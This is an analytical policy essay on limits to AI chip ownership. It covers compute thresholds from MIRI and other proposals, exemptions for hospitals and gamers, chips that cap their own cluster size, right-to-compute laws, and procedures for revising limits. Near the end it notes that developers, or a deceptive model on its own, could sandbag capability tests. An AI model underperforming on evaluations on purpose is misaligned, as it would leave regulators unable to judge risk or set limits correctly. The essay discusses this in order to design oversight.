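The highest figure is more than 6,000 times the lowest, but the limits have different effects. Aguirre's 10^20 restricts how fast an AI may run, so it isn't really a limit on ownership, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it with the hardware limits. A company with 300,000 H100s could comply by running several separate AIs at lower speeds. Only one figure in the comparison, 10^19 or about 10,000 H100s, could serve as an ownership cap.

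A few racks of current hardware are enough to exceed the lower limits. One NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack runs at 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, nearly three times the licensing level in *A Narrow Path*, and four racks would exceed Aguirre's limit of 10^18 FLOP/s.

### How the training limits explain the spread

All three proposals also limit the size of training runs. MIRI chose its hardware limit so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. The next table applies the earlier two-year calculation to all three proposals, with chips at half their 8-bit speed. A "supervised" run is one the developer must register, license or submit for approval.

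| Source | Largest cluster below the lower limit | Time to a supervised run | Time to a prohibited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 7.3 days (10^22 FLOP) | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 101 H100s | 3.2 years (10^25 FLOP) | 317 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| Keep the Future Human | 1,011 H100s | 116 days (10^25 FLOP) | 32 years (10^27 FLOP) |

MIRI's proposal allows the smallest cluster, but an owner who stays below its limit could finish a prohibited run much sooner than under the other proposals. The limit is low because MIRI would prohibit runs 1,000 times smaller than the other proposals would. If MIRI prohibited only runs above 10^27 FLOP and still wanted them to take two years, it could allow 16,000 H100s.

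The long waits in the table assume that algorithms don't improve. If efficiency tripled every year, then after five years the owner of 101 H100s could match today's 10^27 FLOP run in about 16 months instead of 317 years. A fixed limit of 10^17 FLOP/s therefore can't provide 20 years of protection unless algorithmic progress also slows. One reader of *A Narrow Path* similarly objected that monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop algorithms from improving. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits to compensate, while MIRI would restrict the research itself.

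### MIRI's reasons for 16

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts its calculation from its limit on training runs, 10^24 FLOP. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would rather limit what an AI can do, but developers can measure that only after training, when it may be too late. MIRI chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. A run of that size costs about a million dollars and uses less compute than the runs that produced DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

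MIRI doesn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit below the compute used to train them partly because it expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time developers would get more out of the same compute. It admits the limit is a gamble, since 10^24 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

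MIRI thinks a two-year training run on 16 H100s would be impractical, and that the authorities might discover it before it finished. The same chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Training below that level would need no approval, so ordinary experiments could continue on unmonitored machines.

Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. This is a good argument about individuals, but it has little bearing on companies and universities. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the limit allows two servers. Three in the same building is the draft's example of a cluster that would need monitoring.

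MIRI did not propose a lower limit because it would be harder to enforce. It expects the authorities to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

These reasons support a low limit, but not 16 in particular. A limit of 32 would still exempt nearly all hobbyists, and the prohibited run would take one year instead of two. MIRI appears to have chosen 16 as a compromise, since a lower limit would make a prohibited run take longer but would require finding smaller clusters, which are harder to detect.

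The draft allows the limit to be lowered later, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. That would double the time needed for a prohibited training run, from two years to four. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, less than eight months of progress would bring it back to two years.

Scher and colleagues also consider introducing the limit in stages. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to declare and centralise their chips within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. Inspectors could then start with the sites that are easiest to find, but governments would have more time to hide smaller clusters.

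### The "eight GPUs" in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. They suggest that international monitoring could begin when someone owns more than eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024. The authorities would only check that the owner wasn't using them to advance towards superintelligence, though some readers took the proposal as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs.

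The phrase also made people think of gaming cards, although the book meant data-centre chips that cost about $30,000 each. Even so, the best consumer cards are not thousands of times slower than an H100. A contributor to the book's online material accepted that an agreement might have to cover some of them, but thought that covering ordinary laptops would be extremely costly or impossible.

A limit of eight GPUs may not be stricter than MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Eight H100s are half of MIRI's limit, but eight B200s, which NVIDIA announced in 2024, equal about 18 H100s. The draft treaty on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, uses 16 H100-equivalents and gives the same reasons as the later agreement.

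### Why one critic arrived at 64

When MIRI presented the agreement online, one reader objected that the limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to match one. Because those runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough to keep unmonitored owners about 50 years away from matching them, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. That gave a limit of about 64 H100s.

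Both sides in effect rearranged the earlier formula for the length of a training run to find N, the number of chips allowed:

N = C / (T × s)

Here s is the speed that each chip achieves in practice. The reader divided 5 × 10^26 by ten to allow for better algorithms.

| Assumption | MIRI | Critic | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the run (C) | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 50 times higher |
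| Time it should take (T) | 2 years | 50 years | 25 times lower |
| Speed per H100 (s) | 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 times higher |
| Chips allowed (N) | 16 | About 64 | 4 times higher |

MIRI's team replied that the different training limits largely explained the gap, and that the calculation should use the H100's faster 8-bit speed. Correcting the speed alone reduces the critic's answer from 64 to 32.

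The two results look fairly close only because the other differences nearly cancel out. The critic would allow much larger training runs but would want them to take far longer. The limit would be 800 H100s with the critic's C and MIRI's two-year wait, and less than one H100 with MIRI's C and a 50-year wait.

The critic's weakest assumption is the tenfold allowance for better algorithms. If efficiency tripled every year, the allowance would last just over two of the 50 years. Another reader noted that algorithms had already improved more than tenfold over the previous 50 years. A successful ban on research would make the allowance last longer, but the critic's calculation doesn't depend on one.

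The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about what the same amount of compute could produce with later methods. MIRI adds that leading models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

But the critic is right that if dangerous models need far more compute than today's largest ones, a training limit 500 times smaller gives up many useful systems for little extra safety. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would waste a lot of value, but it prefers that risk because it expects a limit set too high to be much worse. Anyone who accepts MIRI's training limit should also reject a limit of 64 H100s, because that many could finish a prohibited training run in six months.

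### Objections to any number

Some critics think that no amount of compute is a good dividing line. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 essay on compute thresholds that compute predicts risk poorly. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, cites Hooker's essay and separates two problems: a model's abilities depend on more than compute, and its risk depends on more than its abilities.

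Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, far outperforms GPT-3. Risk also depends on who can use a model and what safeguards it has, so a weak model that anyone can modify may do more harm than a stronger one under close control.

Abilities can also appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from how tests are scored. Even if the jumps are real, regulators can't rely on predicting the next one and setting a limit just below it.

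There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A hardware limit avoids this problem because inspectors can rate the chips without reconstructing how the owner used them. However, hardware is an even cruder proxy for risk than training compute.

Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, make a related objection to a ban on new American data centres. They say the ban wouldn't directly address the risks and would still leave room for someone to build dangerous AI, so they would prohibit superintelligence instead. ControlAI still supports some hardware rules, and also proposes the licence at 10^17 FLOP/s.

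Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a first filter that prompts a closer look, and having a way to update it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, adds that most things governments regulate vary gradually, so a limit rarely marks a sudden change. Speed limits are useful even though a driver at 66 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 65.

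Like Heim and Koessler's argument, this supports registration or a licence more strongly than a prohibition at 10^19 FLOP/s, because a prohibition would apply regardless of what closer scrutiny found.

A filter also misses dangerous work below the threshold. If good data and methods can make up for a lack of compute, some of the risk will come from clusters that nobody examines. MIRI would therefore restrict research on better methods as well, which would make compute a more reliable guide to what a model can do. But that part of the agreement would probably be harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because the authorities would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

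## Which owners and uses should be exempt?

A limit low enough to make illegal training runs impractical would also cover many owners who pose no obvious danger. The best way to spare most of them is probably to let everyone own a fixed amount of hardware and license institutions that need more. Exempting a type of product, such as gaming cards, would be riskier unless the law also limited how many each owner could have.

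### Lawful owners above a low limit

One new AI server can be enough to exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so the limit would cover many kinds of lawful owner.

| Owner | Typical use | Difficulty under a low limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Research models and simulations | Many unrelated projects share one cluster |
| Hospitals | Reading scans and training diagnostic models | Patient records may have to stay on site |
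| Film studios | Rendering images | Artists' workstations in one building count together |
| Weather services | Forecasts several times a day | Moving the machines could interrupt the service |
| Small cloud firms | Renting servers to other companies | Many small customers add up to one large owner |
| Hobbyists | Running and adapting downloaded models | Few exceed the limit now, but more will as hardware improves |

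Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, about 19 times the limit. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, installed NVIDIA B200 servers in 2025, and just one of these servers exceeds the limit.

Under MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are and accept monitoring, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move into shared, monitored facilities. Princeton would therefore lose physical control of its cluster, while a large cloud company would not. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, because owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

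Remote use would suit some owners better than others. The draft discourages keeping AI chips alongside other computers, which would be awkward for a weather service that runs a single forecast on both kinds of machine. A hospital that used more than 10^22 FLOP to train a model would have to let inspectors see its training data, although the draft requires safeguards for health records.

### Gaming cards and desktop machines

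The next table shows how many current machines it would take to exceed MIRI's limit. The RTX 5090 ($1,999 at launch) is NVIDIA's fastest gaming card, the RTX PRO 6000 (about $8,500) is a workstation card for designers and studios, and the DGX Spark ($3,999) is a small desktop computer for AI developers. The figures use NVIDIA's published speeds without sparsity, and the costs in brackets use these launch prices.

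| Machine | Highest TPP | Memory | Number that exceeds the speed limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 38 ($76,000) | 41 ($82,000) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,060 | 96 GB | 32 ($272,000) | 14 ($119,000) |
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | 128 GB | 127 ($508,000) | 11 ($44,000) |

Gaming cards have become much more expensive since launch. TechSpot put the US price of an RTX 5090 at around $4,900 in 2026, up 41 per cent since February. At that price, 38 cards would cost about $186,000, still well below the $500,000 that MIRI gives for 16 H100s.

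The comparison overstates the gaming card's speed in training. An RTX 5090 reaches its full 16-bit speed only if it also stores running totals in 16 bits. Training usually needs 32-bit totals, which halve the card's speed, and NVIDIA's rating for the H100 is already based on them. With 32-bit totals, it would take 76 cards to exceed the speed limit. Gaming cards also lack the fast direct links of data-centre chips, so a cluster of them would lose more time exchanging data.

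The memory limit produces stranger results. Eleven DGX Sparks would exceed it, although together they have less than a tenth of the TPP of 16 H100s. Their owner could argue that not all of the memory should count, because the AI chip shares it with the ordinary processor. A film studio whose 14 artists each use one RTX PRO 6000 would also exceed the limit if it counted the cheaper type of memory in those cards. A law could avoid this by counting a machine's memory only if the machine also met a minimum speed or had fast links to other machines.

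### Exempting products

American export rules treat gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips. The 2023 rule exempted chips from the AI-chip controls if they had a TPP below 4,800 and their makers had neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Exporters could send faster gaming cards to China through a notification procedure instead of getting a full licence. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 had a TPP of 5,285, so the company made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP below 4,800.

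An ownership law with the same exemption would spare gamers and most small studios, and officials could apply it using a list of products. But it would let one owner collect any number of exempt cards. The RTX 5080 launched at $999 and has a TPP of about 3,600. At that price, a thousand would cost about $1 million and have the same total TPP as 228 H100s, which is 14 times MIRI's limit. The American exemption for cold medicines had the same weakness until Congress narrowed it.

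Faster consumer chips would make an unlimited exemption more generous every year. The TPP of NVIDIA's top gaming card roughly tripled between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, growing about 28 per cent a year. If that growth continued, 11 top cards would match 16 H100s by 2030. A fixed ceiling of 4,800 TPP per card would stop the exemption from growing, but it would bring more ordinary buyers under the rules over time. A card only a third faster than the RTX 5080 would exceed it.

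### Exempting small quantities

The withdrawn export framework of January 2025 exempted small orders. Each recipient could import chips with a total TPP of up to 26.9 million (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards its country's allowance. The White House said at the time that most orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

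This exemption was more than 100 times MIRI's limit because the framework was meant to control where the largest data centres were built. An ownership law intended to prevent small training runs would need a much smaller exemption.

The exemption was a yearly allowance, like the EU's exempt quantities for drug precursors, so a company could have built up 5,100 H100s in three years. An ownership law should instead base its exemption on the total an owner holds at any one time.

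If everyone had a small allowance, nobody would need to apply for it, and officials wouldn't have to judge whether an owner is respectable. The allowance could also replace the exemption for gaming cards. If everyone could hold up to 16 H100-equivalents of any hardware, a family with two gaming computers would have nothing to declare, but a company with 500 gaming cards would have to declare them. As with any limit set in TPP, more owners would exceed the allowance as hardware got cheaper.

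### Licensing trusted institutions

The same export framework exempted approved companies, which it called validated end users. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a company based in the United States or one of 18 close allies could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most other countries. The company had to meet security requirements and place no more than a quarter of its computing power outside this group of countries, with at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it.

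Companies based elsewhere could apply for a national version. They had to make verifiable security commitments and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Chips imported by an approved company didn't count towards its country's cap, so each government had a reason to encourage applications.

An ownership law could license universities, hospitals and weather services in a similar way. The closest chemical equivalent is the EU's special licences for precursors, which let pharmacies and some public authorities hold controlled chemicals for their official duties. A licence would let these institutions keep useful clusters on site, but it would favour those with enough staff to handle the security and paperwork. Carnegie expected the single approval to be used mainly by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the same requirements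 would be much harder for a hospital with 40 chips to meet.

A licence that doesn't cap processing speed allows an institution more computing power as chips improve. If Princeton replaced its 300 H100s with 300 Rubins, it would have at least four times the processing speed under the same approval. Each licence should therefore state a maximum TPP and expire after a few years. It should also require the institution to record who uses the cluster, because a trustworthy university may still have an untrustworthy user among its thousands of account holders.

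### Exempting particular uses

The exemptions in MIRI's draft apply to training and research, and none raises the limit on unmonitored hardware. Its technical body could approve training runs above 10^24 FLOP for uses such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and could presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for the same uses. The draft also leaves research on specific applications, including drug discovery and climate modelling, unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

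A hospital could therefore get permission to train a large diagnostic model, but would still have to keep its chips in a monitored facility. Military and intelligence agencies would not be fully exempt either. Scher and colleagues would let these agencies use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, though they acknowledge that other countries might find this unfair.

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals it covers for medicine and protective research. If chips were exempted by use in a similar way, a buyer's promise about that use would provide little protection without continued monitoring, because an owner can switch a chip from weather forecasting to AI training within minutes.

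An exemption based on use doesn't depend on chip speed, so better consumer hardware wouldn't make it outdated. The harder problem is the overlap between specialised and general AI. A company could train a general model on mostly medical text and apply for the medical exemption. Officials would have to examine what the model could do, and a small agency might not have the staff to do this well. It seems better to register clusters used for specialised AI, but monitor them less closely, than to leave them unregistered.

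### Does renting count as possession?

In ordinary language, someone who rents a chip through the cloud doesn't possess it. The customer decides what it computes but can't move or sell it, and usually can't find out where it is. A law could still define possession to include control over what a chip computes.

If renting didn't count, an ownership cap would be easy to avoid. Someone with no chips could rent 1,000 H100s and complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days, at a cost of roughly $1 million by MIRI's estimate. American export controls have faced the same problem. Carnegie reports that officials worried about Chinese institutions using restricted chips through cloud services in other countries.

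The gap matters less if the cloud provider is supervised. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of the provider's data centre and apply the training limits to every customer, so rented chips wouldn't need to count as the customer's. Even customers in countries outside the agreement could rent chips, although member countries could later prohibit that.

If renting did count, a simple limit on the number of chips would be too strict. A student who rented 24 H100s for an afternoon would exceed it. A law could instead limit chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use. Sixteen H100s running for a year provide

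16 × 8,760 = 140,160 chip-hours.

A customer with that allowance could rent 1,000 H100s for almost six days. This would provide as much computation as owning 16 for a year, but the authorities would have much less time to notice a forbidden run. The law would therefore also need to limit how many chips a customer can rent at once, with a higher limit than for owners. Providers would also have to share customer records, as American pharmacies do for pseudoephedrine, or a customer could use up a full allowance with each company.

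### Chips that limit their own cluster size

An exemption would be safer if the exempt chips couldn't work together in large numbers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could enforce such a limit, and suggests a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses.

In their design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" that controls all data going in and out. This processor can verify the identity of other chips that have the same protection, and it could limit cluster size by exchanging data only with a fixed group of them. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable it.

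If each group could contain at most 16 H100s, a university with 300 could run 18 full-sized jobs at once, but couldn't combine them into one large run. This would suit departments that share a cluster for many small experiments, but would work less well for a weather service if its forecast needed hundreds of chips working together. Owners might get around the limit by passing results between groups through ordinary computers, so the processor would need to detect or slow down that traffic.

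The protection could also expire. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a software update about every three months, without which the chip would not run. Regulators could then lower the permitted cluster size on chips they had already exempted. But whoever controlled the updates could also disable a hospital's computers, and the design allows anyone from the owner to a group of governments to hold that control. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design so that others can inspect it, and discuss guaranteeing some uses permanently.

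No manufacturer appears to sell a chip with all these protections in 2026, though recent data-centre GPUs can encrypt data and prove some facts about their configuration. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect the first ones to have weaker security or simpler rules. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress and still expected chips that could withstand secret attacks by governments to take two to five years to develop. Development would then finish in late 2027 at the earliest, and manufacturing the chips or modifying old ones would take more time. Less secure versions could be ready in months and might be good enough for gaming cards, whose owners are mostly private individuals.

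### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to make it much harder to restrict computing hardware. In April 2025 Montana passed a law that the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* calls the first right-to-compute law in the world. Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025) lets the government restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

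Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) covers services as well as hardware, so the law seems to protect renters too. It defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data centres. They don't include preventing an AI catastrophe, but the list is open-ended and a court might well accept that as a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble showing that it needed a cap when registration and monitoring might be enough.

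Supporters base the right on older rights. Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-202. Legislative findings* (2025) derives it from the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, argued in support of a similar New Hampshire bill that the government should have to justify a restriction in advance. NetChoice, a technology industry group, adds that paperwork alone can amount to a ban. The American cold-medicine rules support that point, since most shops refused to make larger sales rather than register.

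The argument against such a broad right is that it mostly helps companies that own a lot of hardware. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that critics worry the right would limit state and local control of AI projects. Montana's law does not distinguish between a hobbyist with one gaming card and a company with 100,000 H100s. Even the preamble to ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* mentions a concern that some computing resources may pose a high risk to public health and safety.

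Exemptions could help or hurt a limit in court. Sparing hobbyists and hospitals would make it look more carefully tailored. But if the law exempted any number of gaming cards and restricted an equally powerful hospital cluster, a judge might doubt that the danger was compelling. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, partly because an exemption for the first $100,000 of these supplies left only a few large newspapers paying. A limit on general-purpose chips wouldn't single out the press, so the case isn't a direct precedent, but owners could cite it to argue that the government was restricting the tools of expression.

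Owners could also claim that the government had taken their property. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take private property for public purposes, if it paid compensation.

Montana's law binds only state and local governments, so it wouldn't block a federal limit, and the legislature could repeal the law. No other state appears to have passed a similar one. New Hampshire's bill did not become law in 2026 and went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). Idaho's attempt failed in committee.

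Supporters of a limit share part of the liberty objection. Scher and colleagues say monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, even if governments could do it effectively. They would restrict AI research instead, so that ordinary computers never become powerful enough to need monitoring. But restricting research would limit what people may study, teach and publish, which many would consider a greater loss of freedom than a cap on hardware.

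## How could a limit be revised as the technology changes?

The most practical arrangement is probably a timetable that lowers the limit automatically, with a technical body that can speed it up or pause it. If officials must agree to each reduction, owners can do more with their permitted hardware during every delay, because algorithms keep improving. Each reduction also puts some lawful owners over the limit, so those owners will resist it. MIRI would therefore also restrict the research that makes reductions necessary.

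### Six ways to revise a limit

The table compares six rules. Under all of them, officials also have to know how much hardware each owner has.

| Rule | What else officials must measure | Who could distort it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Nothing | Anyone who lobbies over the first number | It becomes looser every year |
| Timetable set in advance | Nothing | Anyone who lobbies over the assumed rate | Progress is faster or slower than assumed |
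| Formula tied to efficiency | Compute needed for a given test score | Developers, who hold the data | The measurement is late or disputed |
| Share of total capacity | Total stock of chips | Large owners and governments that misreport their chips | The limit rises as the industry grows |
| Trigger based on small models | What models trained within the limit can do | Developers who make models do badly on tests | The warning comes too late |
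| Technical body's discretion | Whatever the body considers relevant | Companies and governments with influence over it | It acts late, or a member blocks it |

A timetable could cut the limit each year to a third of its previous level. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two. Owners would know years ahead how much they could keep, and each reduction would take effect unless a legislature acted to stop it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a timetable to cut the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members later brought many of the dates forward.

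Any error in a timetable's assumed rate compounds each year. If computing needs actually fell tenfold a year, the right limit after two years would be 0.16 H100-equivalents, so the timetable's 1.8 would be 11 times too high. If needs only halved each year, the right limit would be 4, and the timetable would have made owners give up more than half of that unnecessarily.

A formula could use the latest measurements to correct the error. Suppose training a model to a certain test score took 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 2 × 10^23 now. The formula would divide the limit by five, from 16 H100-equivalents to 3.2. Some researchers have proposed a similar adjustment for limits on training, using a unit called effective compute. This is the amount of compute that an earlier year's methods would have needed to get the same result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this to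 adjusting for inflation, but notes that experts haven't agreed on how to calculate it.

Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. Its measured value depends on which test officials choose, when in a model's development they run it, and which prompting methods they allow. Companies hold most of the data and may not want to reveal their progress to competitors. A company that wanted a higher limit could also hide its efficiency gains, while one with a licensed data centre might exaggerate them to restrict smaller rivals. Even honest estimates differ so much that after one year the formula could set the limit at 8 H100-equivalents or at 0.8.

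A limit set as a share of total capacity can work well for preventing concentration. A rule that no company may own more than 5 per cent of a country's AI compute would still serve its purpose after chips became faster. Such a limit works badly for preventing dangerous training, because the total keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of compute suitable for AI grows 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, an owner allowed 16 H100-equivalents today could hold 182 in three years. If the compute needed for dangerous training fell threefold a year over the same period, the limit would end up about 300 times too loose. The American rule that ties chip exports to domestic sales has a similar weakness.

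Kumar and Manning compared fixed and relative thresholds for rules on training. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. A threshold kept at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But one enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone, and some models would no longer be covered even though they were no safer than before.

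A trigger based on small models measures the danger more directly. Officials could train models with the compute that unmonitored owners are allowed, using the best known methods, and lower the limit if those models came close to a dangerous ability. With 1,000 H100s, they could finish in less than 12 days a run that would take an owner with 16 H100s two years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year and a reduction in the limit took six months, officials could also train models with 3.2 times the permitted compute to see roughly what owners could achieve by the time the reduction took effect.

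But a test can miss a dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, and that it is hard to prove a model can't do something. A developer could also make a model do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a deceptive model might do this by itself.

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, includes a version of this trigger, letting the agreement's technical body test models from declared training runs to judge whether the limits need to change. But runs large enough to need approval would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so the tests could miss what someone might achieve with a newer method.

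A technical body with discretion could weigh all this evidence, along with factors that no simple formula includes, such as better defences against misuse. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a training threshold needs updating. The body's discretion would also give companies and governments a reason to influence its members. One way to reduce that risk is to lower the limit on a preset schedule unless the body publishes its reasons for choosing a different number.

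### What delay costs

Suppose again that the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of g each year. If a revision takes L years, a limit that was right at the start will be too loose by a factor of g^L at the end. The new limit will be too loose by the same factor if officials based it on evidence from the start of the revision.

| Delay | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
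| 30 days | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 3 years | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |

If revisions are slow, the limit therefore needs a margin of that size from the start. Suppose 16 H100-equivalents is the highest safe limit today. If a revision takes 18 months, the limit has to start at about 3 H100-equivalents when g is 3, or at half an H100 (about one and a half high-end gaming cards) when g is 10. If a revision takes 30 days, the limit could start at 13 H100-equivalents even when g is 10.

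The time between revisions also matters. If officials review the limit every year and each review takes six months, the limit will be based on evidence that is 18 months old by the time they replace it. The UN took about four years to list one precursor chemical after producers began using it. At g = 10, a four-year delay would make a compute limit 10,000 times too loose.

Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of roughly a factor of ten for training thresholds, to allow for future improvements in post-training. The same buffer on a hardware limit would cover a delay of one year at g = 10, or about two years at g = 3, but would leave no margin for other mistakes.

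### The powers in current laws and in MIRI's draft

The EU can change the AI Act's threshold for training compute without passing a new law. Under Article 51, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission is to amend the threshold through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers in an existing law. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, it must first consult experts from every member state. The Commission holds this power for renewable five-year periods, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can revoke it.

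Either of them can also block a particular change. *Article 97 Exercise of the delegation* gives them three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. The change can take effect sooner if both say they won't object. At g = 10, the objection period alone could make a limit 1.8 times too loose after three months and 3.2 times too loose after six.

So far, the harder part of revising a limit has been starting the revision. In February 2026, the European Commission listed a review of the AI Act's compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold dated from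 2023, and dozens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

An update could raise the threshold as well as lower it. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower a training threshold, but also let smaller developers train capable models. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold, which makes the rules more expensive for them and for the regulator. Officials may also learn that the models are less dangerous than they feared, or society may get better at dealing with the risks. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall.

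California's SB 53 gives officials less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, including the one with the threshold of 10^26 operations, but only the legislature can change them. A bill based on a January report would normally take effect the following January, so even prompt action would take about a year. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have let a new state office change the thresholds itself, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

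The same article describes a faster method, in which Congress would let a federal agency put a new threshold into effect before inviting public comments. It also cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval, such as every three years. For AI, the interval would have to be much shorter.

MIRI's draft agreement has the fastest procedure. The director of the technical body could change the limit on unmonitored clusters immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each could veto the change. All the parties would also meet every three years to review the agreement.

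Scher and colleagues say the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But it also lets one country block a reduction, and an unchanged limit allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. If the agreement contained a default timetable for reductions, a country that wanted to stop one would have to persuade the others.

Thirty days may also be too short for owners to comply. The draft gives countries 120 days from the start of the agreement to move covered clusters into monitored facilities, but it sets no separate period for clusters that become covered only after a later reduction in the limit. An emergency reduction could lapse before owners had moved their chips. The director's power would work better for banning certain training runs, which developers can stop at once.

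### The IAEA's "significant quantity"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of each type of material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The agency has used the same main figures since the 1970s, although critics have argued for decades that they are too high. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in detail for lower figures.

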